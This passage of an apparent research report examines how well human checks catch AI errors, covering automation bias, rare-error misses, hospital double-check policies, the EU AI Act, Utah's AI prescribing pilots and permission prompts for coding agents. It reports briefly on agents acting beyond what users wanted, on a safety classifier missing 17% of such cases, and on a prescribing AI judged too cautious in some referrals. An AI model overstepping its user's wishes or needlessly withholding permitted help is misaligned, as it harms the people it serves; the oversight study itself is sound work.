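Developers often add citations so that people can check an AI's answer. The doctors in Chanda's study judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most doctors thought at least one source supported the answer, and on 66% of the others.

Doctors who started with the right answer often gave it up when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Seeing support also made them much more willing to accept correct advice (77% compared with 34%), so overall accuracy rose.

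The researchers did not randomly assign citations, so it isn't clear that the citations changed anyone's mind. A doctor already persuaded by CORA's answer may read an ambiguous source as agreeing with it. A trial that showed doctors the same wrong answers with and without citations would settle this.

Randomised evidence on explanations is discouraging. *AI Consilium* reports that in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors agree more with the AI's diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

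Sources did help in a legal task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who review debt cases in which the defendant never responded. The assistant pointed them to the relevant passages for each legal requirement. Accuracy rose by 6% and reviewing time fell by more than a quarter. Checking whether a document contains a signed agreement is mostly a matching task, which people do better than analytical checks, whereas a citation in a medical answer often needs interpreting. Pointing reviewers to the right page also saves them a search.

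A better display can also raise confidence without making people more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. They missed small errors that had large effects when they used the standard record of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. Saving time is useful, but the added confidence is a drawback because it gives people less reason to look again.

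Warnings have had mixed results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on a classification task with a biased AI. In the first, people copied the AI's mistakes less often when they were told its error rate, and in the second, a general warning had the same effect. In the third, the general warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was helping them, though they copied its bias less when they later worked alone. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that medical AI systems show the uncertainty of their output for each case, but their experiment didn't test this.

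Each of these additions has a drawback. In the simulated consultations, doctors listed the right diagnosis in 75% of cases with the assistant, compared with 62% without it, but the consultations took 10.7% longer.

### Whether a second person helps

In 2000, Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated flying task. An automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Crews did no better than individuals at noticing the unreported problems or rejecting the wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions but didn't help them notice problems the aid missed.

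Later work by Cymek and colleagues suggests that sharing a task can itself reduce attention. In the 2018 monitoring experiment, people who shared the task found fewer failures. In 2023, the researchers replaced the human partner with a robot. Participants searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after the robot had inspected the boards and marked what it found. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while people working after the robot found 3.3.

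Both groups in the robot experiment searched almost the whole surface of the boards and said they had tried hard. The people working with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them, much as the radiographers read "OUT" aloud without realizing it was wrong. A hospital that tracked how long a doctor spent on each AI draft would not detect this kind of lapse.

People sometimes defer less to a machine than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared radiologists who read a scan after an AI with radiologists who read it after another person. The second reader's odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. But the second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found, and the AI raised more false alarms. Final accuracy was therefore lower with the AI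 as first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%).

None of the language-model trials above compared one human checker with two, so we have to estimate the value of a second checker from studies of older tasks. A persuasive draft can mislead two doctors who both read it, just as a confusing label can mislead two nurses. A second doctor who worked from the patient's record without seeing the draft would avoid this shared influence, but would have to do the whole job again.

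### Why rarer errors are easier to miss

A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch, but each one can be harder to catch because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

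At those rates, a checker reviewing 1,000 AI outputs misses 35 of 500 errors if half the outputs are wrong, and 3 of 10 if 1% are wrong. The more accurate AI is still much safer, but the checker catches only 7 of its errors, or about one for every 140 outputs checked. If an AI's error rate fell tenfold, more errors would get through only if the checker's miss rate rose more than tenfold.

Boredom may be part of the reason people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

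The tendency to miss rare targets has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several remedies that Wolfe's team later tried. Pairing two searchers and forcing people to slow down didn't help. The only remedy that worked was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested a related idea, adding extra scans known to contain a target, and found that this was no more sensitive than having two people screen every scan.

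Asking more people can even increase the miss rate if the majority decides. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled images for training an AI. In one condition, where only 10% of images contained the target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and adding more judgements raised the miss rate further. For example, if each of three people independently misses 55% of targets, a majority vote misses 57%. If one person's alarm is enough, the three together miss only 17%, but raise more false alarms.

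There is little direct evidence that the prevalence effect applies to AI outputs. The heart-sound experiment made the AI's errors more common, and most participants still didn't notice, but its blocks always came in the same order. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the error rate in AI-written financial briefs, but used an AI model (Claude Sonnet 5.5) as the reviewer. The reviewer looked things up more when the researchers stated a higher error rate, which is sensible because each check is then more likely to find an error. A person might also check a good AI less because checking seems less worthwhile, and would then miss errors in addition to any they miss through boredom.

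### When a human check makes a good answer worse

Besides accepting wrong answers, checkers can reject right ones, and this becomes the larger problem as AI improves. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of the 50 doctors in their study access to GPT-4 while they worked through diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

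In Chanda's data, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors, after seeing its answers, were right in 608 (82.6%). They avoided 31 of CORA's 92 errors but were wrong in 67 decisions where CORA was right, mostly because they kept a wrong answer of their own. CORA's answers improved the doctors' accuracy, which was only 71% without them, but as a check on CORA, the doctors added more errors than they avoided.

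The heart-sound experiment shows the same pattern. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the people using it were right 81% of the time. When the AI's accuracy fell to 60% or below, people did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it.

Other studies have found similar results. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but their reliance grows more slowly than the reliability justifies, so they fall further short of the best achievable result.

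This is compatible with automation bias, because people who don't know which of the AI's answers are wrong can accept some bad ones and reject some good ones. In Chanda's study, doctors followed correct advice 64% of the time when their own first answer was wrong, and resisted wrong advice 65% of the time when their first answer was right. Urging them to be more sceptical would probably raise the second figure and lower the first.

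The comparison with AI alone has limits. Written cases and multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a doctor learns from meeting a patient, and scoring them by accuracy counts every mistake equally. A doctor who needlessly overrules ten harmless suggestions but stops one fatal dose lowers accuracy but makes patients safer. A checker who can only send a doubtful output back for another look wastes some time when wrong, but doesn't spoil a correct answer.

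If the checker does have the final word and all errors matter equally, the check helps only when

p × d > (1 − p) × w

where p is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, d is the share of those that the checker puts right, and w is the share of correct outputs that the checker spoils. In the dermatology study, d was about 34% and w about 10%, so the doctors would have improved on CORA only if it had been wrong more than 24% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, a checker who corrects 34% of its errors has to spoil fewer than about 1 in 290 of its correct answers to do any good.

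## Rules and deployed systems that set human checks by risk

Most rules on human checks don't require the numbers needed to work out whether a check does any good. They assign work to a risk tier by something easier to see, such as a drug's name or an AI system's purpose, and then specify who must check it.

### Which drugs English hospitals double-check

The 82 English hospital policies that Halligan and colleagues examined agree on very little apart from controlled drugs.

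| What the policy double-checks | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Controlled drugs | 100% |
| Drugs that need a complex calculation | 78% |
| All drugs for children | 78% |
| Intravenous drugs | 77% |
| Chemotherapy or other cytotoxic drugs | 59% |
| Other injections, such as those into muscle | 46% |
| Intravenous fluids | 38% |
| Drugs the nurse doesn't know | 5% |

The law restricts controlled drugs, such as opioids, because people misuse them. They are the only tier on which every hospital agrees, and this tier exists partly to deter theft as well as to catch errors. A second nurse at the drug cupboard can deter theft without working out the dose.

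The case for checking intravenous drugs is stronger. Halligan and colleagues cite error rates of 35% for intravenous doses and 5.6% for oral ones, so a second nurse has more errors to find, and a drug that goes straight into a vein leaves little time to correct a mistake. Other tiers have unclear boundaries. Few policies define a "complex" calculation, and the age at which a patient stops counting as a child varies by hospital.

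Halligan and colleagues suspect that many of these lists grew one incident at a time. For example, after a nurse gives the wrong intravenous fluid, the hospital adds fluids to the list, and nobody tests whether the new check works because it seems obviously sensible. A list that grows this way records what has gone wrong in one hospital, so it is a poor guide to where a second person would catch the most errors.

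According to the Royal College of Nursing, regulations require a double check only for drugs that need complex calculations, so hospitals would be free to shorten their double-check lists.

Most of the policies call for an independent check, but only a minority explain what that involves. Halligan and colleagues also surveyed medication safety officers, the staff who encourage hospitals to report and learn from drug errors. Of the 48 who replied, 4% said that checking followed the policy always, 29% most of the time, and 33% some of the time. One officer wanted a single check for ready-made intravenous products, so that staff would take the remaining double checks more seriously. The study gives no figures for errors caught, so it can't show which of these tiers justify the nursing time they take.

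### How ISMP would choose what to check

ISMP supports independent double checks but advises hospitals against requiring them for every high-alert medication, every vulnerable patient or every risky task. It gives children as an example of vulnerable patients, so the 64 English policies that require double checks for all children's drugs go against its advice.

ISMP first identifies the drugs where an error could do the most damage, including intravenous opioids, insulin, heparin and chemotherapy. It then has the hospital decide which error the check should catch, whether a second person is the best way to catch it, and which other safeguards already cover it. A hospital can therefore decide against double-checking a dangerous drug if a barcode scanner would catch the likely mistake. Of the hospital rules here, this one comes closest to basing the decision on the detection gain.

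Under ISMP's scheme, the checker also has to do more than compare the drug with the order. Both people should separately judge whether the drug, dose and route make sense for this patient. The nurses in White's study caught none of the errors that required this judgment, even with a checklist that prompted them to think, so the instruction may achieve little unless checkers have more time or knowledge.

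ISMP wants hospitals to monitor how often staff carry out the check as designed and to learn from the errors it uncovers. It doesn't ask them to estimate how many errors the check misses, so a hospital could follow the advice fully and still not know the check's detection rate.

Its main argument for a short list is that nurses don't have time to do a long one properly. The Sydney hospital's long list brought no detectable benefit, but the hospital had no short list to compare it with.

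### An Italian survey that seems to favour checking everything

Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026), in *Medical error in neonatal units*, did compare the two. They surveyed 117 Italian hospital units for newborns, and 89 replied. Each unit said which drugs a second person checked during preparation and roughly how many medication errors it had recorded in 2020.

| Second check during preparation | Units | Units reporting 5 or more errors a year | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
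|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 30 | 8 (27%) | Reference |
| High-alert drugs only | 35 | 24 (69%) | 6.00 (2.11 to 18.6) |
| No drugs | 24 | 9 (38%) | 1.65 (0.52 to 5.36) |

The second row includes one unit where a pharmacist did the check. Units that checked only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, which at first seems to count against ISMP's advice.

The units that checked nothing, shown in the bottom row, reported frequent errors much less often than the units that checked high-alert drugs. The survey showed no clear difference between them and the units that checked everything. This makes it hard to believe that checking fewer drugs let more errors through, since the units that checked nothing should then have done worst.

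A more likely explanation is that the survey measured how many errors units reported, not how many they made. Units with electronic error reporting had 4.75 times the odds of being in the high-error group, and those that allowed anonymous reports had 3.11 times the odds, though anonymous forms are very unlikely to cause drug errors. Units in northern Italy had 14.5 times the odds of units in the south and islands, a bigger difference than was associated with any kind of checking. A well-organised unit may well both adopt selective checks, as ISMP advises, and record more of its errors.

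The analysis looked at each factor separately, so it didn't adjust the result on checking for region or reporting system. With only 89 units, adjusting for several factors at once would have left very wide intervals. Causation could also run the other way, if units that noticed many errors added checks for their most dangerous drugs. The units described their checks in 2022 or 2023, at least a year after the counted errors occurred.

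Massenzi and colleagues link selective checks to higher error rates in their abstract, but in their discussion they call selective checks more effective at detecting errors. Both readings fit the figures, because a reported error might be one that a check stopped or one that reached a baby. Counting the two kinds separately would have helped more than a larger survey. Most units couldn't have done this, since about 80% produced no annual report on errors and 55% didn't review whether their corrective actions had worked.

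### The EU rule that requires two people

The European Union's AI Act places AI systems in its main tier, high-risk, based on their intended purpose. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, hiring, credit scoring, public administration and medicine among the areas where the Act treats some systems as high-risk.

The Act's current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires human oversight of these systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The company that supplies the system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias.

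Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since planted errors misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even after a course on evaluating AI output. *How to Test for Compliance* describes a range of ways to enforce Article 14, from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works in a particular setting. A checklist is much cheaper than an experiment, but it could only confirm that someone had told the doctors about automation bias. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

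Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before an organisation acts on it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone.

The requirement for a second person has a large exception. It can be dropped for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The level of checking therefore depends partly on who is using the system. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the people with the most to lose from a mistake may get the weaker check.

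It is less clear whether the two people must work independently. "Separately" suggests that each has to do the whole verification, which would rule out simply agreeing with a colleague. But the article doesn't forbid the second person from knowing the first one's answer. An explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says the two can work for the same organisation and one of them can be the person operating the system. It also suggests that recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

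Even if the two people never speak, both start from the match the software proposed. Two faces that look alike enough to fool the software may well fool both people. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were statistically independent, 4% of false matches would get past both people, compared with 12% at THERP's high level of dependence.

Requiring both people to confirm a match lets either of them stop a wrongful action. It does not help when the software misses a true match, because nobody has to examine the faces it failed to match.

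The logs could also be more useful than two signatures on an insulin chart. If they recorded refusals as well as confirmations, an organisation could see how often the second person rejected a match that the first had accepted, much as breast screening programmes can. Article 14(5) doesn't require this calculation.

None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by purpose, such as biometric identification. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

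### Rules that ask for "meaningful" involvement

British and Californian law use human review in another way, to decide whether other duties apply at all.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human had "meaningful involvement" in it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it, let them contest it, and let them ask for a human to intervene. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, but the Act gives little other detail on what counts.

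California's privacy regulations, whose duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, are more specific about human review. The duties cover significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the AI's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

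The part about other information is the most useful because a reviewer who reads only the AI's output can't notice what it leaves out. That part would exclude a manager who sees only a job applicant's score and clicks "reject", but probably not one who also skims the application.

In both places the importance of the decision sets the tier, even when the risk of an error is low. Both laws also give companies a reason to add a reviewer, and to choose the cheapest one who qualifies, because a decision with enough human involvement falls outside the duties on automated decisions. Neither definition sets a minimum time per case or requires a measure of how many errors the reviewer catches. A reviewer who agrees with the AI 1,000 times in a row may have a very good AI or may not be reading the cases, and both laws leave it to a regulator or a court to find out which.

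### How Utah reduces checks as evidence accumulates

Utah has a scheme in which doctors check an AI's work less as it proves reliable. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company that is testing a product. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for long-term conditions, and the pilot began in January 2026.

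A patient uploads a photo of the prescription label. The AI checks it against pharmacy records, asks about side effects, other drugs and allergies, and then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of doctor review for AI prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes this phase as a 10% sample. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

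The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement because, under the original rule, 250 renewals of mostly allergy tablets and antacids could have ended advance review for blood thinners, which can cause fatal bleeding if a patient takes the wrong dose. The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

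Other Utah pilots use the same structure with different numbers. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce has published the pilot's pass marks. The newest pilots let an AI recommend treatment. Nolla Health's AI, for example, does this for mild acne. In the table, a hard stop is a rule that requires the AI to hand a case to a human.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | New treatments, such as Nolla Health's |
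|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | One doctor reviews the first 250 in each medication group | One doctor reviews the first 250 requests | Two independent doctors review every prescription |
| To move on | State approval, with no numerical pass mark in the original agreement | More than 98% agreement between doctor and AI | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |
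| Next phase | A doctor reviews 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards | A doctor reviews 1,000 requests afterwards, with more than 99% agreement | Doctors review prescriptions weekly, afterwards |
| Long term | Monthly review of 5% to 10% | Monthly random sample | Monthly review of at least 10% |

Pilots start with more checking where the potential harm is greater, so two doctors check new treatments and one checks renewals. How fast the checking then decreases depends on the evidence. In the treatment pilots, a severe adverse event or a critical system failure returns every case to human review. Hospitals' drug lists seldom include a way to increase or reduce checking.

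Legion's two pass marks work well together. The first allows at most four disagreements with doctors in 250 requests, and the second allows at most nine in 1,000. If doctors disagreed with an AI 3% of the time, it would have about a one in eight chance of passing the first by luck, but it would almost certainly fail the second.

### What Doctronic's results show

Utah published Doctronic's first five months of results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and in 31% of those the doctor thought it had been too cautious.

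Fierce Healthcare adds that a second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals, and at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of all the AI's recommendations. The second doctor therefore agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes. But if a second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had objected, this review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed some of the renewals that the first had approved, they might have found errors in those.

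The disagreements seem to have been fairly minor. About three months into the pilot, an update in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated the risk in each one as none, minor, or minor to moderate, and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The state has since started an independent evaluation, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides.

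Utah measures more than any of the other rules here, but it measures how often doctors agree with the AI, so a doctor who approved every renewal without reading it would produce a perfect score. The doctors also judged each case from the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not know to object, which is the same problem as in the earlier example of the wrong weight in the patient's record.

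If doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors, the AI's true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% interval), assuming they notice every error. If they notice only one error in three, as the dermatologists did when they checked CORA, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. Utah's pilots don't appear to test the doctors with seeded errors, so nobody knows which figure is closer.

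High pass marks may also make reviewers less critical. The State of Utah's slides report that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If that rate is around 91%, two careful doctors would not meet a 98% requirement. Legion's psychiatric renewals may be simpler. If they aren't, its AI can pass only if the doctors accept some decisions they would have made differently.

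Letting evidence accumulate is also difficult because the AI may change. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it was too cautious. That might well help patients by shortening their wait for drugs, but the 250 reviewed renewals would then be evidence about an earlier, more cautious version. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has raised a similar concern about companies making significant changes after the initial scrutiny ends.

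In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board raised a more fundamental objection. They asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal is a clinical decision in which someone has to reassess the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answers the objection for the first phase, but the objection is stronger for the later phases, when a drug can reach the patient before a doctor reviews the case, or without any doctor reviewing it.

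A doctor's name will still be on those prescriptions. The agreement protects that doctor from professional discipline if all they did was act as the named prescriber, but patients can still sue. The doctor therefore bears less of the blame than the human in Elish's moral crumple zone, but the purpose of the name is unclear, because a doctor who hasn't seen the case can't catch an error in it.

### How often people approve what an AI agent does

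Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and running commands, often choose how much to check. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for permission before it takes certain actions, but users can turn these requests off. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

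These experienced users were still paying attention. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be a better use of their time, but it depends on noticing the problem before the agent does something they can't reverse.

In a 2026 article on Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reported that users who keep permission requests on approve 93% of them. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But it does mean that users see a long run of requests with few reasons to refuse, and people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare.

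Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a second AI model, which checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. As with the AI scores in breast screening, a machine's estimate of risk then determines when a human gets involved. Anthropic tested the model on a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. Without the same test on users, we can't tell whether they would have caught more.

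## Calculating how much human checking a decision needs

A further check is worth adding if it prevents more harm than it costs. For a single output, that means

p × g × H > c

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong when they reach the checking stage, g is the detection gain from the further check, and H is the average harm avoided for each error that this check catches. The cost of checking one output, c, includes staff time, delay, and the harm done when a checker wrongly changes a correct output. H and c must be in the same unit, such as pounds.

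For the first person who checks an output, g is that person's detection rate. For a second person, g is the amount they add to the first person's detection rate, which may be small if the two checks are highly dependent.

Manufacturers have long had a simpler version of this rule. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) describes a tipping point proposed by the quality expert W. E. Deming: the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. A factory should inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces is above the tipping point, and none if it is below. This version has no term for g, so it assumes inspectors find every defect. With human checkers, the tipping point becomes c/(g × H), which is twice as high if a checker catches half the errors.

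### Why high stakes don't justify a check by themselves

Suppose each AI error costs £1 million, the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and a check costs £5. The check then pays for itself if it raises the detection rate by only 0.05 percentage points. Higher stakes reduce the gain a check needs, but a check that doesn't raise the detection rate at all is worthless however high the stakes are. A trial would need more than ten million seeded errors to reliably distinguish a gain of 0.05 points from zero, so anyone who defends a check with so small a gain is guessing. Staff time would probably do more good in a check with a gain large enough to measure.

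High stakes also make wrongful changes more harmful. If w is again the share of correct outputs that the checker spoils, and each spoiled output does as much harm as an AI error, checking adds (1 − p) × w × H in expected harm. When H is so large that staff time hardly matters, H cancels out, leaving the earlier condition that p × g must be greater than (1 − p) × w.

H has to be the average harm of the errors the check catches, which can differ greatly from the average harm of all errors. Suppose nine errors in ten are label mismatches that cost £100 each, and the tenth is a bad treatment decision that costs £100,000. The average harm of all errors is £10,090. If the checkers catch mismatches but no bad decisions, as in White's simulation, H is £100. A hospital that used £10,090 for H would overestimate the value of the check about a hundredfold.

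### A worked example

The inputs in this example are illustrative, except for the detection gains, which come from the March 2026 simulation trial. An AI system makes errors in 2% of its outputs, one error in ten is serious, and a second check takes 5 minutes. Every 1,000 outputs therefore contain 2 serious errors. With a detection gain of 11.4 percentage points, second checks on all 1,000 outputs catch an extra 0.228 serious errors, or about one per 4,400 checks.

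| Detection gain | Checks per extra serious error caught | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3 points (experienced nurses) | About 2,600 | 216 hours |
| 11.4 points (all nurses) | About 4,400 | 365 hours |
| 0.7 points (bottom of the trial's interval) | About 75,000 | About 6,300 hours |
| 0 points | No number is enough | No amount is enough |

If an hour of staff time costs £60 and the gain is 11.4 points, catching one more serious error costs about £22,000. That seems worth paying to prevent a fatal insulin overdose, but far too much to prevent a wrong invoice. The 4,400 checks would also catch about nine minor errors, if the gain is the same for minor and serious ones. These figures are very uncertain, because the trial's adjusted estimate was consistent with an improvement of only 1%, which is used in the third row of the table.

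The second check also has to be a better use of money than the alternatives. One checker who catches 66.3% of errors misses 0.67 serious errors per 1,000 outputs. Halving the AI's error rate would prevent about 0.34 of these, more than the 0.23 that a second checker would catch. Redesigning the system is the better choice if it can halve the error rate for less than 5 minutes of staff time per output.

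The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service gives similar guidance on when a check adds value. A check detects errors but doesn't prevent them, so a hospital should first consider changes that make the error less likely or easier to spot. A risk assessment then covers what could go wrong, how severe the result would be, how easy it would be to detect, and whether something already controls the risk.

The guidance suggests that an independent second check may be more valuable for complex or high-risk medicines and situations, high-risk routes, and work by new or inexperienced staff. It also lists every calculation, however simple, and any step where a member of staff thinks a check would help. Most of these are reasons to expect a high p or a high H. Calculations may also have a high g, because a colleague can redo them without seeing the first answer. But the 2026 trial gives reason for caution about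 including inexperienced staff, since it found no measurable benefit from a second checker for early-career nurses. The guidance doesn't set a general threshold for adding a check, because the need for one depends on local conditions.

### Three AI outputs with different stakes

An error does less harm if somebody notices it while they can still undo it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends concentrating human attention before changes that are hard to reverse, as well as where uncertainty is high or the action affects other people. This can go into the calculation of H. If a share s of errors would surface in time at a repair cost of R, and the rest would do harm L, then

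H = s × R + (1 − s) × L

The table applies this to three outputs an AI system might produce in a hospital. All the inputs are illustrative. The detection rates are within the range found in experiments on AI errors, and c covers only staff time and delay, at £1 a minute.

| | Internal summary | Patient letter | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error (p) | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Errors that surface in time (s) | 90% | 50% | 20% |
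| Cost of repair (R) | £5 | £50 | £500 |
| Harm if the error doesn't surface (L) | £55 | £550 | £25,000 |
| Average harm per error (H) | £10 | £300 | £20,100 |
| Errors one person catches (g) | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Value of one person's check (p × g × H) | £0.25 | £4.80 | £80 |
| Cost of that check (c) | £3 | £3 | £5 |

**The internal summary needs no routine check.** The AI summarises a staff meeting for the people who attended. A check would cost £3 and prevent only 25p of harm, even though the summary has the highest error rate of the three. The attendees will notice most mistakes, and a correction is easy to send. The hospital might check a sample once or twice a year to see whether the error rate has changed. If staff start copying these summaries into patients' records, errors will be harder to notice and do more harm, so the hospital should redo the calculation.

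When the AI drafts a letter to a patient about a test result and the next appointment, the letter needs an automated check and then a check by one person. That person's check is worth £4.80 and costs £3. A second person who raised the detection rate by another 10 points would add only £1.20 in value, so one person is enough.

Software can compare the dates, drug names and doses in the letter with the patient's record for a few pence. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* lists details worth verifying in AI-written notes, including doses, allergies, left and right, and the word "not", though nobody has tested whether checking this list reduces harm. Software can also look for omissions. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* (2026) describes rules that flag an AI summary for human review if it lacks a section,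 leaves out a mention of suicide, or is less than half the expected length. A flagged summary may still be fine, because these rules also pick up harmless differences.

The automated check reduces the value of the human one. If the software removes a fifth of the errors and a person catches 35% of those that remain, the person's check is worth £3.36, barely more than its cost. With slightly better software, the hospital could check a sample of letters instead of every one.

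Some systems need redesigning before anyone decides how to check them. In *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* (2026), nurses reviewed 188 texts that a small AI model had written for bladder cancer patients. Only 7 needed no editing, 52 needed major revision, and 7 had to be withheld or rewritten. At that rate, a better model would help far more than a second reviewer. Another option is to redesign the output so that errors are easier to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with AI output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. For example, a draft letter could show the relevant line of the patient's record beside each statement.

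Suppose an AI proposes a dose of an intravenous drug. Staff can't take the drug back once it is in the vein, and they may not notice an error until the patient becomes ill. A pharmacist should therefore calculate the dose independently from the prescription and the patient's weight, and enter it before seeing the AI's figure. If the two figures differ, a third person decides.

This takes perhaps 5 minutes longer than reading the AI's answer and agreeing with it. At these stakes, the extra time is worthwhile if it adds 2.5 percentage points to the detection rate. Experiments haven't shown that judging first catches more AI errors, but none of them sent disagreements to a third person, so the hospital should measure whether this arrangement improves detection by that much.

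Wrongful changes matter most here. If the pharmacist could overrule the AI on their own and wrongly changed 1 correct dose in 200, the expected harm would be about £100 per dose, more than the £80 the basic check is worth. Requiring a third opinion on every disagreement should prevent most of this harm.

Software should also block doses outside a safe range. Better still, the hospital could eliminate some errors by using an ordinary dosing formula instead of a language model. Someone would still have to weigh the patient in case the recorded weight is wrong.

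### Using confidence to choose which outputs to check

Deming's all-or-nothing rule applies when a checker can't tell in advance which outputs are riskier. If the hospital checks a random 10% of letters, it gets about 10% of the benefit for 10% of the cost. But if it can identify the riskier letters, checking only those can be worthwhile even when checking every letter isn't.

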